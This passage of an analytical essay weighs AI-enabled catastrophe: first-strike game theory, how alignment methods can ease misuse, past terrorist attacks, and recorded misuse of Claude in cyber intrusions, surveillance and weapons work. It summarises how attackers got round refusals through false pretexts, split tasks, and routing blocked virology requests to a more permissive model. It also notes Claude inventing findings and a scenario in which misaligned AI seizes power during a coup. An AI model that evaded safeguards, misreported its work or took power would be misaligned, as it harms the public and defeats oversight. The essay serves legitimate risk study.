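- It favours attackers over defenders, or the more intelligent side over the better-equipped side.
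- An attacker can prepare for it cheaply or quietly.

Tyre illustrates the advantage of intelligence by imagining two AI systems fighting with fleets of drones. One scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the other 150. If the less intelligent system would need only a few extra drones to make up the difference, the rest of the world could defeat an attacker with a more intelligent system by outproducing him. If even a vast number of extra drones would not be enough, a small lead in AI could be decisive.

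A weapon's cost determines whether a ban on it can work. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they are hard enough to make that other countries have been able to limit their spread. A ban would do little against a weapon that was just as hard to defend against but cheap and easy to hide. Tyre thinks that if no such weapon exists, many AI systems could together defeat an attack by the strongest one, as long as the strongest is not too far ahead of the next best and the others do not collude with it.

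Tyre expects the conditions to hold, because an attacker can choose the weakest front. Even if defence had the advantage at first, new inventions could reverse it within months.

One reader objected that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. Similarly, German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War without winning the war. Tyre replies that aggressors usually want to take things rather than destroy everything, and that people mostly remember evenly matched conflicts because one-sided ones end quickly or never begin, but he says he is unsure what to make of the objection. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a single superior weapon lets anyone conquer and govern the world. It is less reassuring about mass killing, since Russia cannot use its nuclear weapons to govern Ukraine but has enough of them to destroy it.

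### Why a peaceful holder might strike first

Even holders who prefer peace might attack. Bostrom calls one such situation "safe first strike". It is his main example of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. He illustrates it with the Cold War, when the American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads. By the mid-1960s each side had a fairly secure ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, known as a second-strike capability, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. Before that, American war plans had favoured striking first in a crisis much more strongly.

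Bostrom then imagines that submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, or might at least have expected to, and mutual fear could easily have started a war. Amodei worries that AI could create similar conditions by finding submarines or disabling the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment for nuclear retaliation, though he is not sure that any of this is feasible. Zweibelson (2026) goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AGI exceeds nuclear precedents and that conventional military frameworks cannot contain it.

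A small game with invented numbers shows how the number of rivals affects the temptation to strike. Each holder either waits or strikes. Peace is worth 100 to him and a successful first strike is worth 60, since he survives but loses much of what made peace attractive. A failed strike is worth 0, and so is being struck. A strike succeeds with probability 0.9. If q is the chance that no rival strikes, the expected values are:

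- Strike: 0.9 × 60 = 54
- Wait: q × 100

Striking therefore pays when q is below 0.54. If each of k rivals independently has a 5 per cent chance of striking, q is 0.95^k. With 12 rivals, q is 0.5404 and waiting is still very slightly better. With 13, q falls to about 0.513 and striking pays. The more each holder distrusts the others, the fewer rivals it takes:

| Chance that each rival strikes | Number of rivals at which striking pays |
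|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 62 |
| 5 per cent | 13 |
| 10 per cent | 6 |
| 20 per cent | 3 |

Herd compares his scenario to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the others do. In the game modelled here, by contrast, a holder who was certain that everyone else would wait would also wait, unless he valued victory at more than about 111, as a tyrant might. The problem is mistrust, which can reinforce itself. Once there are 13 rivals, every holder who does the calculation has a reason to strike, so every holder should expect the others to strike as well.

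The danger grows with time as it does with the number of rivals. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance of striking in a given decade, the chance of getting through three decades with four rivals is the same as that of getting through one decade with 12. This fits Herd's view that a handful of holders could coexist for a while but not for ever.

The game assumes that a strike is as likely to succeed against 13 rivals as against one. If the attacker instead has to defeat each rival separately, with a 0.9 chance each time, his chance of defeating all 13 is about 0.25. Striking is then worth about 15 and waiting about 51. Waiting is better for any number of rivals in this case, because each extra rival lowers the value of striking by 10 per cent and the value of waiting by only 5. But if his chance against each rival were 0.99, striking would again be better against 13. The result therefore depends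 heavily on whether one attack could disable every rival at once, or nearly so.

The game also assumes that attackers can prepare in secret. If defenders could detect and stop half of all attacks before they did any harm, a strike would be worth only 27. Each rival's chance of making a harmful attack would fall to 2.5 per cent, and it would take 52 rivals to make a strike worthwhile. Fear of retaliation might also discourage some attackers, which would further raise the number of rivals needed.

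Finally, no holder can verify that the others are keeping an agreement. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that rivals have a reason to act early because they can't easily tell when one of them is about to gain a decisive advantage. It proposes a shared AI programme with oversight that every party can verify. In the game, inspections that lowered each rival's chance of striking from 5 to 1 per cent would raise the threshold from 13 rivals to 62. Inspections that ruled out secret preparations would leave holders who prefer peace with no reason to strike, however many there were. They would not change the mind of a holder who preferred conquest, but they might expose him in time.

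### How making AI safer can make misuse easier

Coups and first strikes both need AI systems that reliably do what their holders want, which is also a goal of much alignment research. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whose argument Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine, infers that intent-aligned AGI would concentrate power in its operators' hands. Operators with a monopoly or near-monopoly on such systems could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone.

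Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the definition of alignment cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on whose goals the system shares. If an AGI were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, it would ignore nobody's interests. The answer also depends on whether the system keeps its original goals or adopts new ones whenever its holder changes his mind. A system with fixed goals is harder to use for a long and changing plan, but it becomes misaligned if its holder's goals change for good reasons.

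Current techniques are less reassuring than these possibilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but a developer with other preferences could use it to make the model comply. Constitutional AI replaces the human judges with another AI model. Its inventors acknowledged that this makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung). Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and can make the model either more honest or more deceitful.

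Access to these techniques is unequal. Anyone who can type a prompt can try to trick a model into misbehaving, but retraining it requires permission to fine-tune it. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings, which only the developer has unless someone publishes or steals the parameters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by designers as the most straightforward case, and note that a government or dictator could force designers to cooperate. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from misuse by the developer.

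Corrigible systems, which people can correct, including by changing their goals, present a similar problem. Safety researchers value corrigibility because they expect to make mistakes, but whoever gains control of a corrigible system can give it bad goals. A system that firmly resisted misuse might refuse to take part in a coup, but its developers might find it hard to fix any mistake they had made about what counts as misuse.

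The trade-off does not apply to every safety measure. Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs, does not seem to help a malicious holder as directly. Slowing the race between developers could reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative.

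The two dangers can also occur together. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems were misaligned, the attempt would make it very easy for them to take power for themselves.

### How the danger changes from one holder to billions

With a single holder, everyone's safety depends on his character, and later on the character of whoever inherits or steals the system.

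A few holders can stop one another from conquering the world, but this may not protect the people who live under them. Amodei imagines a world divided into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where each power represses a population that has no powerful AI of its own. The balance between holders also might not last. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader could pull further ahead until it was effectively the only holder.

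Which motives are dangerous depends on how many holders there are. Among billions, even very rare motives are enough to create a danger. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of such actors would not be very alarming. A handful becomes alarming when they face an incentive that would move an ordinary leader, such as fear of being attacked first.

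The risk of war could be highest somewhere in between, with perhaps several dozen holders. They might be too numerous to trust one another or agree on inspections, while each was still strong enough to hope that a surprise attack would succeed. With billions of roughly equal holders, conquest should become much harder, because a would-be ruler would have to defeat or win over nearly everyone else and then govern them. A mass murderer has to do neither, so spreading personal AGI widely protects better against tyranny than against mass murder.

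## What past attacks and recorded AI misuse show

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside any government. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. It had money and scientists and wanted to kill enormous numbers of people, but its biological attacks seem to have harmed nobody. Cases like this show what has stopped would-be mass murderers. Reports of AI misuse, most of them from 2025 and 2026, give some idea of which obstacles AI has begun to lower.

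### Aum Shinrikyo

*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, is the fullest account of the programme and draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

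Between 1990 and 1993, the cult Aum Shinrikyo made hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it hoped was a biological weapon. Members sprayed it near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places, and apparently nobody fell ill. One member nearly drowned in a tank of it and showed no symptoms afterwards.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained bacteria that could hurt anyone. Even if it had, he expects it would have failed at growing, handling or spreading them. The head of the programme lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a job rather than reading about it. When Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the study, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, CNAS website, 2011). He thought chemical weapons depended less on that kind of skill.

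On 20 March 1995, Aum released the chemical nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. For comparison, Anders Breivik, acting alone with a bomb and guns, killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. His manifesto recommended biological weapons, but Bleek knows of no evidence that he obtained any.

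If an attack has many stages, help with several of them can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each. He would succeed about once in 400 attempts. If an AI system doubled his chance at three stages that depend mainly on knowledge, he would succeed about once in 50 attempts, or eight times as often. These numbers are invented, and the whole attack would remain nearly impossible if any single stage did.

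Aum might also have failed to act on good advice. The cult tested its first product on mice, saw no toxic effect and sprayed it anyway. Bleek writes that the group had a short attention span and gave little thought to technical difficulties, and he warns that a future group may be less inept.

Fear of the police also hampered the cult. It avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because investigators might trace the order, and it dismantled its facilities in 1990 when it expected a raid. But the police missed a chance in 1993, when they took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell and nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

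### The anthrax letters and Kaczynski

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter.

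If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker already had the expertise, material and laboratory that Aum lacked. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread an aerosolised biological weapon or anthrax. The sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since the letters contained warnings about anthrax or instructions to take an antibiotic. An AI tutor would have added little to what someone with Ivins's training knew, but it might matter more to someone who had Aum's intentions and lacked that training.

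Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, taught mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. He mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23 others. He had the patience that most murderers lack but, as Joy observed, the wrong expertise for a biological weapon. He mostly targeted individuals he associated with modern technology. If he had been willing to use an AI system, he could have learned another field from it.

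These cases fit Amodei's argument that the motive and the ability for mass killing rarely coincide. But a small set of famous cases can't show how rare that combination is.

### How rare mass-casualty terrorism has been

After the Tokyo attack, several prominent politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions, which had turned out to be wrong. In the deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, the attackers used hijacked airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people.

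In the 31 years since the Tokyo attack, no terrorist attack with an unconventional weapon has killed 1,000 people. That record only loosely limits the underlying rate of such attacks. If they happened at random once every ten years on average, the chance of 31 years without one would be e^(−3.1), or 4.5 per cent. At one every 30 years, it would be 36 per cent. One a decade therefore looks too high for this period, but one every 30 years is quite plausible.

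The earlier example of a billion holders assumed one successful attack a decade, so it describes a world that is probably more dangerous than the recent past. It doesn't show whether AI would make the world that dangerous, because it assumes a constant rate of attacks and AI might change that rate.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Small groups have gained power from cheap technology before. *Power to the People* (2020), by the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, describes how dynamite, patented by Alfred Nobel in 1867 and used mainly in mining and construction, became a favourite weapon of anarchists and revolutionaries. The Kalashnikov rifle later became a favourite of insurgents because it was cheap, durable and easy to use, and because communist states made and exported it in huge numbers. Cronin argues that violent groups usually adopt technology that is already cheap, simple and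 widely available, and seldom rely on the most advanced weapons.

Like dynamite, AI is a commercial product with mostly peaceful uses, and customers can use it without understanding how it works. If Cronin's pattern holds, the danger would come more from last year's systems, once anyone can get them, than from the newest ones.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Unlike dynamite, an AI system can do physical damage only through a person, a machine or a vulnerable computer network. A company that hosts an AI model can also refuse a request or close an account, while a shop has no control over dynamite it has sold. An open-weight model is closer to dynamite in this respect, except that copying it costs almost nothing. Neither dynamite nor the Kalashnikov normally lets one person kill thousands. Cronin's history is therefore better evidence that AI could make small attacks more common than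 that it could make an enormous one possible.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude, its AI model, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and the harm it describes is information theft.

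The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Aum had done something similar with its ordinary members, who helped run its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. Dividing up the work can hide its purpose from an AI system as well as from people.

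Claude found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If a person had to do only the rest, one operator could do the work of roughly five to ten. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. But it could carry out several operations a second, which no human team could match.

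### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, uncovered a larger theft. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that an unknown person wrote prompts in Spanish telling Claude to act as an elite hacker. The attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes the breaches to a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group.

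According to Gambit's technical report, which Live Science summarises, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include duplicates, dead people or people living abroad. Claude generated and executed about 75 per cent of the remote activity. The attacker wrote just over 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker got round its safeguards in 40 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, helped produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers.

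One of the targets was a municipal water and drainage utility. Dragos, in *AI in the Breach*, describes how the attacker compromised the utility's office network and then tried to break into its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Dragos, a company that specialises in protecting such equipment, found that Claude did most of the technical work. Of these intrusions, this one came closest to an attack that could kill people. But an attempt to reach a control system is several steps away from poisoning a city's water or cutting it off, and utilities can also have manual controls and safety checks.

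### Small groups and the skills they still need

Anthropic published more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them were break-ins by unrelated attackers:

| Attacker | Reach | What the AI did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it; ran phishing campaigns | Theft of email from at least eight organisations and of over 300,000 identity records |
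| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About 200 organisations through one software supplier | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of login tokens | Theft of millions of payment card records; extortion |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for software flaws around the clock and found over a dozen possible new ones in a month | Theft of personal data on students and citizens |
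| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Ran parallel attacks, some without supervision | Theft of 26 gigabytes from an earlier victim; failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | Helped to exploit a new flaw and build a search engine for stolen data | Exposure of people linked to a political movement, whom anyone could look up by name |

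Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The hacktivist is its best example, because one person did what would previously have taken a team. But the other attackers were hardly beginners. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The spies probably had government backing.

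*Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos' investigation of how attackers use AI, found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much they get out of it. By contrast, Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse found that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Anthropic says the difference is now orchestration, meaning how attackers organise AI systems to carry out an operation. The two findings may be compatible, since managing a team of AI agents is itself a skill. Together with the individual cases, they are good evidence that AI lets small, fairly capable groups do the work of larger ones, but much weaker evidence about what AI does for someone with no relevant skill.

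More AI involvement did not always mean more harm, either. Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation reduces the labour each attack takes and lets criminals go after more victims, but it does not determine how badly each victim suffers. This suits a thief, who gains from each additional victim, but someone who wants to cause one catastrophe needs a more destructive method.

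### Surveillance and persuasion

Some operators misused AI to gain power over other people rather than to steal. An operator linked to Iran used Claude to design parts of a domestic surveillance system that would combine number-plate recognition with data intercepted from mobile phones. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily propaganda for a radio station and to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president. Claude refused when the same operator asked it to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

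Persuading large numbers of people was harder than writing to them. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic examined had little visible effect on real readers. The operators with the widest genuine audiences reached them through state broadcasters they already had. Private conversation worked better for fraudsters. A Chinese company that ran dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

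These cases give limited support to the concern about powerful holders. With AI, a censor or propagandist needed fewer staff, but still got most of his power from a state or a broadcaster.

### Weapons projects and biological research

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to work on guidance systems for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that work without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

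A freelance team in Russia used Claude to work on a swarm of attack drones that would choose targets, including people, without human approval. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware. The team already had equipment and expertise, so it could make use of Claude's engineering work.

The five biological cases in Anthropic's report also involved experts, all of them working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It suspended their access because they had evaded its regional restrictions, and it was concerned because their research could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine.

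How much help they received varied a great deal:

- One online platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Anthropic's filters blocked work on making a virus more dangerous, the platform's developer arranged for a more permissive model to handle such requests. He was back within days of a ban.
- A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters confined him to weak models, and Anthropic estimates that they gave him limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.
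- Another scientist used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour.
- Two researchers redesigned toxins or venoms with few interruptions, because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says its cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. They show that trained scientists want this help and will go to some trouble to get it, but they provide little evidence about the disturbed loner Amodei describes, who has no laboratory or doctorate.

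### Attackers who consulted chatbots

A few people have consulted a chatbot before a physical attack. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal acts.

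In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

Neither man killed anyone else. Their questions show that attackers will use AI when it is convenient, but not that either man needed it. People made bombs long before chatbots existed, and investigators often find ordinary internet searches on an attacker's phone. In the cases described here, investigators have not attributed any mass killing to help from AI.

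### Why the recorded cases may mislead

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they are not typical of misuse. They therefore cannot show how common misuse is. Nor can we use the 832 banned accounts to estimate the rate of attempts at mass murder, because one attacker can open many accounts and breaking into a computer is very different from trying to kill many people.

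Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the data also omit anyone who evaded both. No company monitors a person who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. Cisco Talos saw one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

A company that reports on the misuse of its own product also has mixed motives. Such cases are embarrassing, but they can advertise how capable the product is and how carefully the company watches it. Anthropic concludes that only trusted users should have the most advanced biological capabilities. That policy would leave companies like Anthropic deciding whom to trust. The Mexican case has better support because Gambit recovered a lot of material from the attack and Dragos helped examine it. But both companies sell security services, so they too have reasons to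 draw attention to the threat.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The fact that weaker systems haven't led to a catastrophe is limited reassurance about stronger ones, especially if they can plan and keep working toward a goal for weeks.

Finally, nobody knows how well these attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic treats uplift as the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gives an attacker, but it saw these attackers only while they were using Claude. Measuring uplift properly requires comparing people who have an AI system with similar people who don't.

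## What experiments show about AI help for attackers

Researchers measure uplift by giving an AI system to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups' results. Most of these studies concern biology, because a biological weapon is one of the few ways one person might kill a very large number of people. For cyberattacks, researchers more often let an AI system attack a simulated network on its own.

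### How an uplift study works

An uplift study recruits participants who resemble the attackers of concern, usually novices or trained scientists. In the best designs, researchers randomly assign them to two groups so that skill and enthusiasm are about equal in both. The control group can use only the internet, while the other can also use AI systems. Everyone attempts the same harmless task, which requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. Assessors then judge the results against a fixed standard, ideally without knowing who had AI.

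Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio. If 10 per cent of the control group and 20 per cent of the AI group succeed, AI has doubled the success rate. In the formula L = N × r × s, doubling every attacker's chance of success, s, doubles the expected number of successful attacks.

These studies can't measure r, the rate at which people attempt an attack, because every participant has agreed to try. The researchers may also pay participants to keep coming back, which would supply some of the persistence that Amodei thinks most murderers lack. If an AI system encouraged hesitant people to start or kept impatient ones working, an ordinary uplift study could miss much of the effect.

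### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 76 participants access to the internet alone and 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that block dangerous biological requests were off.

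The participants attempted five tasks. Three were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. Staff provided an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
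|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) | 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7 per cent | 62.5 per cent |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for that task was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly.

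Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the pooled analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

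In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, doubling the chance of success at three stages made the whole attack eight times as likely to succeed. If AI multiplied the chance by only 1.4 at each of those stages, the attack would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, or 0.4 to 18 times using the ends of the interval. However, the trial shows little sign of this compounding. The same model gave a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

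The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The control group's actual rate was much lower, which left a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is still fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices can do in a laboratory.

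In the control group, five people with almost no laboratory experience taught themselves all three core tasks from the internet. This doesn't show that one novice in 15 could make a biological weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. Participants also didn't have to obtain a dangerous organism, avoid the police or spread anything. The result is still useful because experts had disagreed about what novices can do unaided, and later trials now have a baseline, as one of the trial's senior authors explains in an essay published by METR (2026).

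### Why tests of planning show larger effects

Early studies tested planning rather than laboratory work, and found that AI helped little. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, compared plans for biological attacks that people wrote with and without AI, and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's participants used public models, which refused some requests, whereas OpenAI's used a research version with fewer restrictions. Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

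Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling would be consistent with the laboratory trial, whose intervals include it, but a tripling would not. Anthropic also used a different kind of test, which measured how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of this sort have often had only eight to ten participants.

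Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study of desk work. Novices answered hard biology questions or completed computer tasks from eight sets of tests, taking up to 13 hours in some cases. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI beat experts without it.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them is less impressive than it sounds. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, and another 47 with technical training did the computer tasks. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. But the effect is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

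AI can help much more with written tasks than with laboratory work, for several reasons. A novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it, but to carry out a procedure they have to understand it well enough to notice when it is going wrong. Written tests may give marks for a partly correct plan, while one serious mistake can ruin an experiment. Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the Hong trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

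Doubling a plan's test score also doesn't necessarily double its chance of success. A novice's plan that AI raises from 30 to 60 per cent of the available marks will still fail if the missing 40 per cent includes an essential step. A smaller gain, from 90 to 100 per cent, might turn a useless plan into a workable one.

Users may also fail to use a model well. In the desk study, AI systems working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more heavily were not noticeably better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. A personal AGI that asked for a photograph when it needed one would depend less on its user's skill at writing prompts.

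### Wrong advice and newer models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis of the laboratory trial, suggests that both bad advice and lack of practice held novices back. It examined notebooks and AI conversations from the DNA assembly task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials, a decision they could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones.

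Of the 56 people originally in the AI group, only 29 began their last attempt with both the right materials and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29, or 41 per cent, completed the task. Dividing by all 56 instead gives 21 per cent, which makes the physical work look about twice as hard.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written prompts much better. If a newer model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. The counts also don't show how many people in the control group made the same mistake.

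Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a planning trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, involving 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. On a scale from 0 to 1, plans for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but even the best plans were not fully viable. This is evidence that AI helps people with expertise plan such an attack. It doesn't show whether they could carry out a better plan, or whether a novice would gain as much.

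AI systems tested without a human partner have had mixed results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the point where scientists had to choose the next experiment. The best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but seldom chose the right next step, even though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The benchmark comes from a start-up, has only 20 tasks, and treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer.

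OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly warns that tests based on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can complete alone. The test uses benign organisms and is simulated, so it measures the model's decisions but not anyone's skill with equipment.

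Researchers struggle to run human trials fast enough to keep up with new models. The METR essay says that four leading models came out during the laboratory trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The author proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. This would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards when a trial found a problem. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded.

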